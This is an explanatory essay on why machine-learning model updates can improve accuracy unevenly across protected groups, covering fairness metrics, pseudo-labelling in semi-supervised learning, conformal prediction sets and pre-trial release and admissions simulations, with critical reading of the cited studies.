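# Why gains in machine-learning accuracy fall unevenly across protected groups

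## What it means for a better model to help groups unevenly

Organisations often replace their machine-learning models. A lender retrains its credit model on another year of loans, or a hospital buys a newer version of its X-ray-reading software. The usual argument for switching is that the new model is more accurate, meaning that it gets a larger share of cases right on a test set of labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. Because a test set contains many kinds of people, one group may receive most of the improvement while another receives none, or ends up worse off than under the old model.

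Suppose a test set holds 1,000 people, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The old model is correct for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, and the new model is correct for 93% and 81%. Overall accuracy rises from 88.0% to 90.6%, and a developer announcing the new model would probably give only those two figures. The new model makes 24 more correct predictions for group A and 2 more for group B, so group A accounts for 2.4 of the 2.6 points gained.

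Some of that imbalance comes from group size. Four-fifths of the people are in A, so A would have supplied about 2.1 points of the overall gain even if both groups had improved by 2.6 points. The gain is uneven because A's accuracy rose by three points and B's by one.

### The overall gain is a weighted sum

Call the new model's accuracy on a group, minus the old model's accuracy on the same group, the group gain. The overall gain is then the sum of the group gains, each weighted by the group's share of the test set:

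overall gain = (A's share × A's gain) + (B's share × B's gain) = 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 points

Overall accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of people, so it is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by group size. The difference between two models' overall accuracies is therefore the weighted average of the group gains. This identity is exact for any number of groups, provided that each person belongs to only one group and both models are tested on the same test set. If the test set changes between versions, overall accuracy can change even when no one's prediction improves. The old model in the example would score 89% instead of 88% on a test set that was 90% group A.

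Because B's weight is only 0.2, its accuracy can fall while overall accuracy rises. Had B's accuracy fallen by five points in the example, overall accuracy would still have risen by 1.4 points. B would have had to lose 12 points to cancel A's three-point gain. Each correct prediction counts equally, whichever group the person belongs to, but a developer who looks only at overall accuracy has little reason to notice what happens to a small group. That developer could not tell the new model above from one that gained two points on A and five on B, because both would have improved by 2.6 points overall.

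In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example of how a single model's overall accuracy can hide a difference between groups. If 90 test cases come from one group and 10 from another, a system that is right about everyone in the larger group and wrong about everyone in the smaller one is 90% accurate. Their remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each group. Evaluators have to judge how finely to split the groups, because each group's accuracy is itself an average over the people in it. Barocas and colleagues cite Gender Shades, a test of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women as a whole or on darker-skinned people as a whole, so splitting by sex alone or by skin tone alone would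 have understated the problem.

### Changed decisions inside a group

A group gain is a net figure too. When a new model replaces an old one, some cases go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these positive flips and negative flips. For any group,

group gain = (positive flips − negative flips) ÷ number of people in the group

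If a new model is right about 160 of the 200 people in group B, the same number as the old model, B's gain is zero. But the new model may have corrected 15 of the old model's mistakes and made 15 new ones, in which case 30 people, 15% of the group, now get a different answer. A borrower whom the old model rightly approved and the new one wrongly turns down is worse off, even though the group's accuracy hasn't changed.

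Flips on this scale are common. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, trained on the same large photo collection from different random starting points. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the validation images. Because equal accuracy means that flips in the two directions must balance, swapping one copy for the other would produce negative flips on about 5.2% of images. In another experiment, they trained a smaller network twice. The error rate went from 30.24% to 30.29%, but 6.44% of images were negative flips. Positive flips must then have been about 6.39%, so roughly one image in eight changed between right and wrong, while the error rate changed by only 0.05 percentage points. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with ResNet-152, which cut the error rate sharply, produced negative flips on about 3% of images.

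Yan and colleagues' explanation is that separate training runs can reach quite different solutions with about the same average error. The resulting models make a similar number of mistakes, but on different examples.

This matters when groups start from different error rates, because a group with more errors has more room for flips in both directions. Yan and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the negative flip rate by the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate, which is the rate expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. In the opening example, that benchmark is 0.90 × 0.07, or 6.3%, in group A and 0.80 × 0.19, or 15.2%, in group B. Real models share many of their mistakes (the smaller network's negative flips came to about 30% of its benchmark), so the actual rates would be lower. Still, if the overlap were similar in both groups, members of B would be more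 than twice as likely as members of A to lose a correct prediction, even though the update raised accuracy for both groups.

### Protected groups and how to measure their treatment

A and B could be any two sets of people. The cases that attract most concern involve protected groups, whose members share an attribute, such as race, sex or age, on which discrimination is restricted by law or widely considered wrong. The legal lists differ. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* names nine protected characteristics, including disability, religion or belief, and sexual orientation. For employment in the United States, the list in *Who is protected from employment discrimination?*, published by the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the employment rules, includes genetic information and covers age only from 40 upwards. The British act refers to age groups in general, so a 25-year-old's age can be a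 protected characteristic in Britain but not under the American list. Researchers tend to define the groups more loosely. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) refers to groups defined by attributes such as gender or ethnicity.

Here, the advantaged group is whichever of two groups the existing model treats or predicts better, and the disadvantaged group is the other. This is narrower than some usage. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which describes a widely used software toolkit for measuring bias, calls a group privileged if it has historically had a systematic advantage. The two definitions will often pick out the same people, but they may not for a particular model.

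Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but different mistakes often have different consequences for the person affected. For example, a lender can refuse someone who would have repaid, or lend to someone who will not. The table below breaks down the old model's results from the opening example. Here "positive" means that a borrower repays, and we assume that the lender approves everyone the model predicts positive.

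| Old model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 |
| Would repay (true label positive) | 400 | 80 |
| Approved, would repay | 360 | 64 |
| Approved, would not repay | 40 | 24 |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| Positive rate | 50% | 44% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive, which is 80 out of 200 for B and doesn't depend on the model. The positive rate is the share of the group that the model predicts positive, which is 88 out of 200 (64 correctly and 24 incorrectly), or 44%. The true positive rate is the share of the group's actual positives that the model predicts positive, 64 out of 80. The false positive rate is the share of its actual negatives that the model predicts positive, 24 out of 120.

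Three common measures of fairness compare these rates between groups:

- The statistical parity difference is the advantaged group's positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's: 50 − 44 = 6 points. It ignores whether the predictions were right.
- The equal opportunity difference is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's: 90 − 80 = 10 points. Among people who would repay, members of B are less likely to get the loan.
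- The average odds difference is the mean of the absolute gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate: (10 + 10) ÷ 2 = 10 points.

The last definition uses absolute gaps, whereas Bellamy and colleagues keep the signs when they average the two gaps. They also subtract in the opposite order, disadvantaged minus advantaged. Their version gives zero for the table above, because B's lower true positive rate cancels its higher false positive rate. A reader comparing two studies needs to know which version each used.

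A new model can also improve on some measures and worsen on others. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who repay, so its equal opportunity and average odds differences would be zero. But its positive rates would equal the base rates, 50% and 40%, so the statistical parity difference would grow from 6 points to 10. Whenever base rates differ, some of the change in statistical parity after an update may come from more accurate predictions.

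All these rates depend only on which side of a threshold each prediction fell. Log-likelihood also depends on how confident the model was. It is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, averaged over examples, and values closer to zero are better. If that probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9 for one example, the example's score improves from about −0.51 to −0.11, but accuracy stays the same because the model's answer was already right.

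### Gaps in levels and gaps in gains

Most of the well-known findings about unfair models concern how well one system performs for each group at one time. Barocas and colleagues, for example, cite a test of five commercial speech-recognition systems, all of which had much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. Measuring a gap in gains requires comparing an old system with a new one. In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) write that earlier work defined group fairness over one model, whereas they compare models before and after semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled examples to a small labelled training set.

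When a model is updated, the change in the gap between two groups' accuracy levels equals the difference between their gains. In the opening example, A gained three points and B gained one, so the gap grew from 10 points to 12. Someone who tests only the new model finds the 12-point gap but cannot tell whether the update widened it from 10 or narrowed it from 15. If the new model had instead scored 93% on A and 88% on B, B would have gained eight points to A's three, but a level test would still rightly flag the remaining five-point gap.

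So an update that favours the disadvantaged group can still leave a plainly unequal model. Conversely, if two groups start level and one gains more, the resulting gap may be too small for a test of the new model to detect, but a series of such updates could add up to a large gap.

### Two senses of "disparate benefit", and three views

The literature has no settled name for unequal gains, and the most natural candidate, "disparate benefit", has two meanings. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), a legal and economic argument for regulated algorithms, uses it for gains from better prediction that "disproportionately accrue to disadvantaged groups". *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), which examines the effect of averaging several neural networks, uses the plural for gains that "unevenly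 favor different groups", whichever group gains more. The gains in the 2025 paper mostly do not favor disadvantaged groups, so reading its title with the 2019 meaning would be misleading.

Zhu and colleagues add to the confusion by calling the same kind of unevenness "disparate impact", a term American discrimination law already uses for a rule that doesn't mention a group but falls more heavily on it. From here on, "disparate benefits" is a neutral term for gains, or changes in error rates, that differ between groups when one model replaces another.

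Researchers disagree about which groups usually gain most from a better model. Zhu and colleagues' results on semi-supervised learning support the view that improvements go mainly to groups the model already served well, and that a badly served group may even lose accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues instead expect that better prediction will often help disadvantaged groups most. A third view, which builds on Chen and colleagues' breakdown of a group's errors, is that there is no general pattern, because a group's gain depends on why the old model was wrong about it. The model may have had too few training examples or been too simple to fit that group, or the recorded data may not contain enough information for any model to predict correctly.

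## The view that improvements favour groups the model already serves well

Much of the evidence for this view comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a developer trains a model on the few labelled examples, uses it to label the rest, then retrains on everything. The method is popular because labels are expensive, particularly when an expert such as a doctor has to provide them, and it usually raises overall accuracy. But the new labels include the first model's mistakes, and that model is rarely equally accurate for every group.

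### How a model passes on its mistakes

The baseline is the model trained only on the labelled examples. If it correctly classifies 90% of group A and 60% of group B, and each group has 1,000 unlabelled examples, its guesses, known as pseudo-labels, will be wrong for 100 members of A and 400 members of B. The next round of training treats all 2,000 pseudo-labels as true.

A baseline's mistakes tend to cluster. If it gets one kind of case in group B wrong, it will probably give the same wrong label to all similar cases, and the next model will learn that consistent pattern. Scattered mistakes would do less harm, because a model can still learn the right answer for a kind of case if most labels on such cases are right.

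Some methods train on unlabelled examples without explicitly assigning them labels. They make an altered copy of each example, for instance by cropping a photograph or rewording a sentence, and penalise the model when its predictions for the original and the copy differ. Zhu and colleagues treat this as equivalent to assigning labels, because the prediction for one version serves as the label for the other. If that prediction is wrong, training pushes the predictions for both versions towards the wrong answer.

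One safeguard against wrong pseudo-labels is to keep only those with high confidence scores. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) tested such a filter on photographs of the sky, and between 94.6% and 97.7% of the labels it kept were correct. Training on them brought no consistent gain over ordinary training of the same length. The filter had mostly accepted easy, distinctive skies and left out ambiguous scenes with mixed cloud. A filter may therefore protect a badly served group from wrong labels but leave it with hardly any new ones.

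Starting from balanced data does not prevent this. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) examines FixMatch, a widely used method with a confidence filter, on ten classes of photographs with four labelled examples each. The pseudo-labels were heavily skewed towards some classes throughout training, apparently because some classes look alike.

### The benefit ratio and the error bound

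To measure how much each group gains, Zhu and colleagues propose the benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (new accuracy − baseline accuracy) ÷ (ideal accuracy − baseline accuracy)

Ideal accuracy is what the model would reach if every training example had a true label, so the ratio is the share of a group's possible gain that the method achieves. Suppose semi-supervised learning raises group A's accuracy from 60% to 75%, and full labels would have raised it to 90%. A's ratio is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. If group B's accuracy falls from 40% to 38%, when full labels would have raised it to 80%, its ratio is −2 ÷ 40, or −0.05. Zhu and colleagues consider a method fair when all groups have the same ratio.

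Their theory explains how a ratio could become negative. It covers a simplified version of the method, in which the developer trains the baseline fully and then trains once more on its pseudo-labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the analyst picks a small δ,

error after semi-supervised learning ≤ η + s + √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ N)

- η is the expected share of wrong labels in the combined training set, which equals the baseline's error rate times the fraction of examples that had no label. Zhu and colleagues regard this as the main source of disparity.
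- s reflects how far the pseudo-labels spread their probability over several classes. It is negligible if the method turns each prediction into one definite answer.
- The square root is sampling error, which shrinks as the total number of examples, N, grows.

The corresponding limit for the baseline has no η term, only irreducible noise (error that no model can remove given the recorded features) and a sampling error, which is larger because the baseline uses only the labelled examples. Adding unlabelled data reduces sampling error by Δ but introduces wrong labels. If s and the irreducible noise are equal, the predicted benefit ratio is 1 − η/Δ. The ratio is negative when η exceeds Δ, meaning that the wrong labels add more error than the extra examples remove.

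For a group with 100 labelled and 9,900 unlabelled examples, and with δ at 0.05, sampling error falls from 0.296 to 0.030, so Δ is 0.266. If the baseline error rate is 10%, η is 0.099 and the predicted ratio is 0.63; if it is 28%, η is 0.277 and the ratio is −0.04. The break-even point is an error rate of about 27%.

### Experiments on photographs, topics and comments

Zhu and colleagues tested three popular methods, MixMatch, UDA and MixText. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, MixMatch with 25 labels per class steadily improved accuracy on cars, which the baseline already recognised well. Accuracy on dogs rose a little but stayed low, and it fell when five of the classes had only 12 labels each. In another test with 150 labels in total, two of the ten classes lost accuracy under MixMatch and four under UDA.

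The pattern was similar for Yahoo! Answers, where the model sorts questions into ten topics. Topics with higher baseline accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios, and some of those with the lowest baseline accuracy had ratios near zero. For CIFAR-100, models learned to sort photographs into 20 broad categories, and their accuracy was then measured on the 100 narrower categories within them. Some of the narrower categories had negative ratios.

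The experiment most relevant to protected groups used Jigsaw, a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or harmless. Zhu and colleagues formed eight groups by pairing each of four racial identities mentioned in the comments (Asian, Black, Latino and white) with each of the two true labels. They then tried to even out the benefits, first by sampling the smaller groups more often and then by adding labels.

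| Jigsaw setting | Lowest benefit ratio | Highest benefit ratio | Groups losing accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced, 400 labels | −13.82% | 29.47% | 3 of 8 | 19.28 |
| Labelled data balanced, 400 labels | −11.29% | 33.93% | 2 of 8 | 17.29 |
| All data balanced, 400 labels | −7.41% | 40.63% | 1 of 8 | 15.29 |
| All data balanced, 800 labels | 3.85% | 25.00% | none | 7.64 |

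Balancing raised average accuracy across the groups from 66.7% to 67.9%. But balancing the unlabelled comments requires their true labels, so Zhu and colleagues describe that step as impractical and use it to show the most that reweighting could achieve. The effect of doubling the labels is also uncertain. The paper's main table gives a standard deviation of 7.64 points for 800 labels, whereas an appendix table gives 11.69 for 800 and 7.64 for 1,200. If the appendix is right, doubling the labels reduced the standard deviation by only about half as much as reported.

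### Weak points in the argument

The formula 1 − η/Δ compares upper limits on error, not the errors themselves. Zhu and colleagues argue that the two limits are about equally tight, but a real error can lie anywhere below its limit, so the limits may differ in the opposite direction from the errors. The proof also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for a model chosen before anyone looks at the data. Training fits the model to the data, and the formula omits the usual correction for this, which grows with the model's flexibility. The formula gives a good reason to expect harm to badly served groups, but a developer couldn't use the 27% break-even point above to predict which groups will be harmed.

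The two-round version is also harsher than real practice, because most methods relabel the data many times as the model improves, so they can correct early mistakes. Zhu and colleagues call their version a worst case and suggest that relabelling may be one reason some badly served classes gained in their experiments. Well-served classes improved in most of their results, but badly served classes got worse in only some of them.

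A more serious problem is that most of their groups are the classes the model is predicting. A model can improve on cats by calling more animals cats, which makes it less accurate on dogs. The same trade-off doesn't apply to women and men applying for loans, because both groups include people who will repay and people who won't. CIFAR-100 is a better comparison, since the five kinds of thing in each broad category share that category's label.

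Each Jigsaw group, too, contains only one true label, so a racial identity could have a positive ratio in one half of the table and a negative one in the other. In the unbalanced run, the new model got better at catching toxic comments that mention Black or Latino people and worse at clearing harmless ones. For comments that mention white people, the reverse happened. Toxic comments that mention white people lost accuracy even though they were the largest of the eight groups in the unbalanced data. The identities are those of the people mentioned, so the results don't show whether the model treats Black and white commenters differently.

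Some of these differences may be noise, because the table gives one figure per group with no range. The last negative ratio, −7.41%, would fit a fall of two percentage points where a gain of 27 was possible (−2 ÷ 27). The paper's description of its data implies about 142 test comments per group, so a two-point fall would be around three comments.

The benefit ratio becomes unstable when little gain is possible. If a group's baseline accuracy is 88% and its ideal is 90%, losing one point gives a ratio of −0.5. For a group with a baseline of 40% and an ideal of 80%, the same loss gives −0.025. This probably explains why, for gender on Jigsaw, the standard deviation across groups was 12.9 points for accuracy but 88.5 points for the benefit ratio.

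### Other tests, for and against

*Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) proposes a correction to semi-supervised learning and includes a class-by-class check, inspired by Zhu and colleagues, that gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, a version of FixMatch raised overall accuracy from 87.3% to 93.9% and accuracy on the worst class from 70.1% to 82.3%, so the worst class gained more than the average. On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, overall accuracy rose from 62.6% to 69.3%, but accuracy on the worst class fell from 28% to 23%. That is a difference of five test photographs in a single run, and the original FixMatch scored 29% on its worst class. The clearest harm came from an unbalanced set of skin images, where pseudo-labels favoured the most common class and average accuracy across classes fell from 26.9% to 22.0%.

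*Fairness Without Labels* (Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) provides a recent counterexample. The researchers started with a classifier that guesses gender from a photograph. On a test set of mostly East Asian faces, it correctly classified 97.9% of men but only 48.6% of women, which is no better than chance. They used it to label FairFace, a racially balanced collection of photographs, and trained it once more on those labels. Accuracy on women, the badly served group, rose to between 57.1% and 65.4%, depending on the confidence threshold, while accuracy on men fell to between 93.5% and 97.6%.

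Whether accuracy on women rose or fell depended on the unlabelled photographs. When Dong and colleagues used only Black faces, accuracy on women fell to 43.7% and accuracy on men rose to 99.1%. When they used only East Asian women's faces, accuracy on women rose to 74.6%. Unlabelled data may therefore help a group more when the data resemble that group. But this classifier predicts gender, so the trade-off between classes also applies. Labelling more faces female automatically raises accuracy on women and lowers it on men.

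The benefit ratio also fails for men in the face study. Training on FairFace's true labels gave 95.4% for men, 2.6 points below their baseline, so the "possible gain" in the formula is negative. At the strictest threshold men lost 4.5 points, and dividing one negative number by the other gives a ratio of about 1.7, which looks like a large gain even though men's accuracy fell. For women, the ratio is a sensible 0.54.

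Dong and colleagues also tested a form of balancing that needs no hidden labels. They kept equal numbers of examples confidently pseudo-labelled as men and as women. With repeated training at the strictest threshold, accuracy was 82.4% for men and 77.3% for women, compared with 97.4% and 54.1% without balancing. Overall accuracy rose by about four points, but much of the narrowing of the gap came from lower accuracy for men.

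*Classifier-Dependent Benefits of Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Android Malware Attribution* (Islam, Hasan and Rahman, 2026) reports another result contrary to this view, though for apps instead of people. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that a model finds with how often the model is right when it names that class. Pseudo-labels raised the score for adware, the hardest class, from 12.5 to 26.3, but for harmless apps only from 62.8 to 63.6. However, Islam and colleagues broke down the results by class for only one of six classifiers, at the setting where it had gained most overall. Another classifier, a random forest, lost 3.1 points of accuracy when labels were scarcest.

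Two earlier studies address fairness directly. *Leveraging Semi-Supervised Learning for Fairness using Neural Networks* (2019) found that more unlabelled data improved both accuracy and fairness on census income records, but it used a method designed to promote fairness. The analysis in *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) implies that unlabelled data reduce discrimination by making the model depend less on which examples it happened to train on, but increase it by adding wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues give most weight to the wrong labels.

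A similar process occurs when generative models train on their own output. Guo, Xi and colleagues (*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, 2025) had a vision-language model answer each of a set of mathematics questions several times, then retrained it on the answers that matched the known solution. The questions were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, but 51.1% of the answers kept were for the easiest level and almost none were for the hardest. Over further rounds, the questions the model always got right took up a growing share. The filter had removed wrong final answers, so the imbalance was in the quantity of training data, as with the sky photographs. Methods that gave hard questions more weight scored an average of 3.86 points higher than the unweighted procedure.

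A different selection rule can reverse the pattern. In *UniEvo-VL* (2026), a model learned from corrected versions of its own drafts, skipping those that a critic judged satisfactory. It improved mainly on prompts where it had first scored badly, and its average scores on easy prompts fell by one to four points out of 100. Hard prompts also had more room to improve, and because prompts were sorted by their first scores, some low scores would probably have risen on a second attempt anyway. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) reports that performance improved most on mathematics tasks of moderate difficulty, and improved little or got worse on those that were very easy or very hard for the model. These studies compare questions and prompts, so they are evidence about the mechanism but not about how protected groups fare.

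### When the model only advises

A model can also help some groups more than others when a person makes the final decision. Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a list of candidate answers. The developer uses separate labelled examples to choose a cut-off, so that the list contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. The lists are longer when the model is less certain.

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether such lists help people equally with cases from different groups. They recruited 600 participants online and assigned 200 to each of three tasks:

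- choosing a person's occupation from 20 options after seeing a photograph for one second, with groups defined by the apparent age of the person shown;
- choosing an occupation from ten options after reading a short biography, with groups defined by the subject's gender;
- choosing one of eight emotions after hearing an actor speak, with groups defined by the actor's gender.

In each task, 50 people had no help, and three other sets of 50 each saw a different kind of list. The first kind used a single cut-off for everyone. The second used a separate cut-off for each group, so that every group's lists contained the right answer about 90% of the time. Researchers had widely recommended this "equalized coverage" as the fair option. The third kind used a related method that fixes the average length of the lists. Each participant answered 50 test questions and earned a small bonus for every correct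 answer.

The table shows odds ratios, which are the odds of a correct answer with the lists divided by the odds without them, after adjusting for each question's difficulty. A value of 1 means the lists did not help.

| Group shown in the task | Single cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs: middle-aged | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs: older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
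| Photographs: age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies: women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies: men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices: women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices: men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

The results on photographs fit the view that help goes to groups the model already serves well. The model was most accurate on younger people, who also benefited most, and its accuracy differed by 22.2 points between the best and worst age groups. Using a separate cut-off for each group made the inequality worse, because including the right answer more often for a difficult group requires longer lists, which narrow the choice less. The gap in average list length between age groups grew from 0.75 answers to 3.16.

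The voice task shows that a gap in accuracy does not always lead to a gap in benefit. The model was 7.8 points more accurate for one gender than for the other, but with a single cut-off the lists were almost equally long and both groups benefited about equally. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend making the lists equally long. However, groups can benefit unequally even when their lists are similar in length. With the method that fixes average length, the lists for women's and men's biographies differed by only 0.01 answers, but the odds ratios were 1.91 and 1.42.

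The apparent harm to older people was not statistically significant, and only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed someone in that group. The stronger evidence is that separate cut-offs produced a larger gap than a single cut-off in all three tasks. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Cresswell co-wrote, found the same ordering when language models replaced the participants, though the gaps were often very different in size. In the voice task with separate cut-offs, one group's odds ratio exceeded the other's by 79% with language models, compared with 28% with people. Across four tasks and five ways of making the lists, the paper also found that benefits were more equal where list lengths were more equal, and less equal where coverage was more equal.

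That advice may depend on who uses the lists. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users. An expert who can recognise the right answer whenever it appears needs only a list that contains it, however long. Someone who picks at random from the list does much better with a short one. The participants recruited online were probably somewhere in between, so equal coverage might still be the fairer target for specialists who can check every candidate.

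## The view that better prediction helps disadvantaged groups most

The opposite view is that better prediction helps disadvantaged groups most because poor prediction hurts them most. Landlords cannot reliably tell which tenants will stop paying, so some ask everyone for the first and last month's rent in advance. An affluent tenant barely notices, but a poor family may have to move in with relatives or even become homeless. With better predictions, landlords could drop the rule for most tenants, and poor families would gain most. Kleinberg and colleagues give this example and a similar one about car loans, where interest rates are high partly because many borrowers fall behind. They admit that both are somewhat conjectural.

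The argument needs three premises, which they don't set out separately:

- The old process makes more mistakes about disadvantaged people, or its mistakes cost them more.
- A better predictor can remove those mistakes.
- Whoever makes the decisions uses the better predictions in a way that helps the people affected. A landlord with perfect predictions could still ask everyone for a deposit.

Their evidence comes from two simulations, one of college admissions and one of the decision to jail or release people awaiting trial.

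### College admissions with and without race

The admissions data come from a national survey that followed American children from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. Kleinberg and colleagues kept the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. They built models that used high-school records to predict whether a student's college grade average would fall below 2.75, and simulated a college that admits the half with the best predictions. One model excluded race, another included it, and a third used it only to adjust the inputs so that white and Black students had the same average grades and test scores.

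They then ranked white and Black students on separate lists and varied how far down the Black list the college went. They compared the models at the point where 14% of the admitted class went on to average below 2.75. Black students made up 7% of that class with the race-blind model, 11% with the adjusted inputs and 19% with the race-aware model.

The models differ because high-school results predict college results differently for white and Black students. A race-blind model has to fit one relationship to everyone, and 90% of this sample is white. The race-blind model put some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth, while the race-aware model correctly put those same students in the safest tenth.

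This example compares two models, so it is the closest of the three to a model update. It shows how a new input can help a group whose outcomes the old model mispredicted. But the 19% also depends on the college's choice of a racial target, which is separate from its choice of model. The figure also looks extreme, because a class of half the sample that was 19% Black would have to include about 450 of the 469 Black students, unless the simulation reweighted the data. Kleinberg and colleagues also don't report how much accuracy each group gained.

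### Pre-trial release in New York City

The stronger evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers had records of 758,027 such decisions from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model on about 444,000 of them and tested it on another 111,000. The model used gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Its inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

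Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. They released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

A full comparison is harder, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. The researchers first used the court rota, which assigns similar cases to lenient and strict judges. They knew the outcomes for defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, so they simulated jailing more of those defendants in order of predicted risk. Stricter judges had jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants, which cut missed appearances by 18.7%. Following the model's ranking, they could have achieved the same cut by jailing an extra 6.3%.

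The best-known result also involves releasing people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would have had the same outcomes as similar defendants who had been free. On that assumption, New York could have jailed about 15% of defendants instead of 26%, a fall of 42%, with no more missed appearances. They estimated that this would mean about 20,000 fewer people in jail each year. In data on felony defendants from 40 large urban counties across the country, the equivalent fall was 24.5%.

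The estimate is too high if judges jailed people for good reasons that the records don't show. As a worst case, the researchers assumed that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court if released. The estimated fall in jailing then shrinks to 18.5%, although the jail rate printed beside that figure implies a fall of only about 11%. Some of the judges' mistakes therefore seem avoidable even under this very pessimistic assumption.

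Judges might also have been pursuing other aims. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) distinguishes different preferences about whom to jail from systematic prediction mistakes, which it defines as misjudging a group's risk given its recorded characteristics. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make such mistakes.

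### Who would have gone free

If jailing falls by the same percentage in every group, the groups jailed most often gain most. Black and Hispanic people were 82% of the defendants in the New York test data but 89% of those whom judges jailed. The published shares imply that judges jailed about 31% of Black defendants and 16% of those who were neither Black nor Hispanic. A 42% cut in every group would lower the first rate by 13 percentage points and the second by 7.

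But a city could instead jail as many people as before and use the model only to choose them. Missed appearances would fall by 24.7%, but the Black share of the jail population would rise from 57.3% to 59.8%, while the Hispanic share would fall from 31.6% to 30.2%. Black defendants would be slightly more likely to be jailed than under the judges. Requiring the model to jail the same proportion of each group would prevent this, and missed appearances would still fall by 23.0%. So whether Black defendants benefit depends heavily on how the city uses the extra accuracy.

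Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, built a similar model for the same city and years. They tested whether it treated white and Black defendants alike when their actual risk of missing court or being rearrested was the same. Because these outcomes were missing for jailed defendants, they compared 268 judges of varying leniency and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. When set to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did, the model recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants of equal risk.

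Most of that gap is among defendants who would have broken the rules. The estimates imply that the model would have released about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would have complied, the estimates show a clear racial gap only when the model is set to release fewer people.

The judges also had a gap, so the new model's eight-point gap doesn't by itself mean that Black defendants would lose from the switch. Judges released 76.7% of white and 69.5% of Black defendants, and *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of that difference, or about five points, to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model releasing the same number of people could have produced a larger disparity than the judges did. That fits the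 rise in the Black share of the jail population in the earlier study.

Judges also have to act on the predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues reanalysed a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on a simple risk prediction. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other eight judges' decisions did. New York later introduced its own tool, which the news report *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* describes as an aid for the city's 200 or so judges, who still make the decision. The simulated 42% is therefore an upper estimate of what such a tool would achieve in practice.

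### From replacing judges to replacing models

The pre-trial study compares an algorithm with people, who make some mistakes that algorithms don't. The judges were inconsistent, and they gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to the defendant's record. The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, using no data on how defendants later behaved. Jailing people in the order this model predicted worked better than the judges' real decisions and gave roughly half the improvement that came from predicting risk directly. The model had learned the judges' usual practice without whatever swayed them on the day, such as mood or a defendant's appearance.

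An organisation that already uses a model has removed most of that inconsistency, so its next model has less to correct. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their boosted trees achieved a 25% larger improvement than logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. A city that had already replaced its judges' rankings with logistic regression would have had four-fifths of the benefit, and switching to boosted trees would have added the last fifth. Kleinberg and colleagues don't say which racial groups would have received that fifth.

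Arnold and colleagues also tested a simple regression model. Its gap between white and Black defendants of equal risk was 6.7 points, compared with 7.9 for the boosted trees. The difference is small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that the more sophisticated model was fairer.

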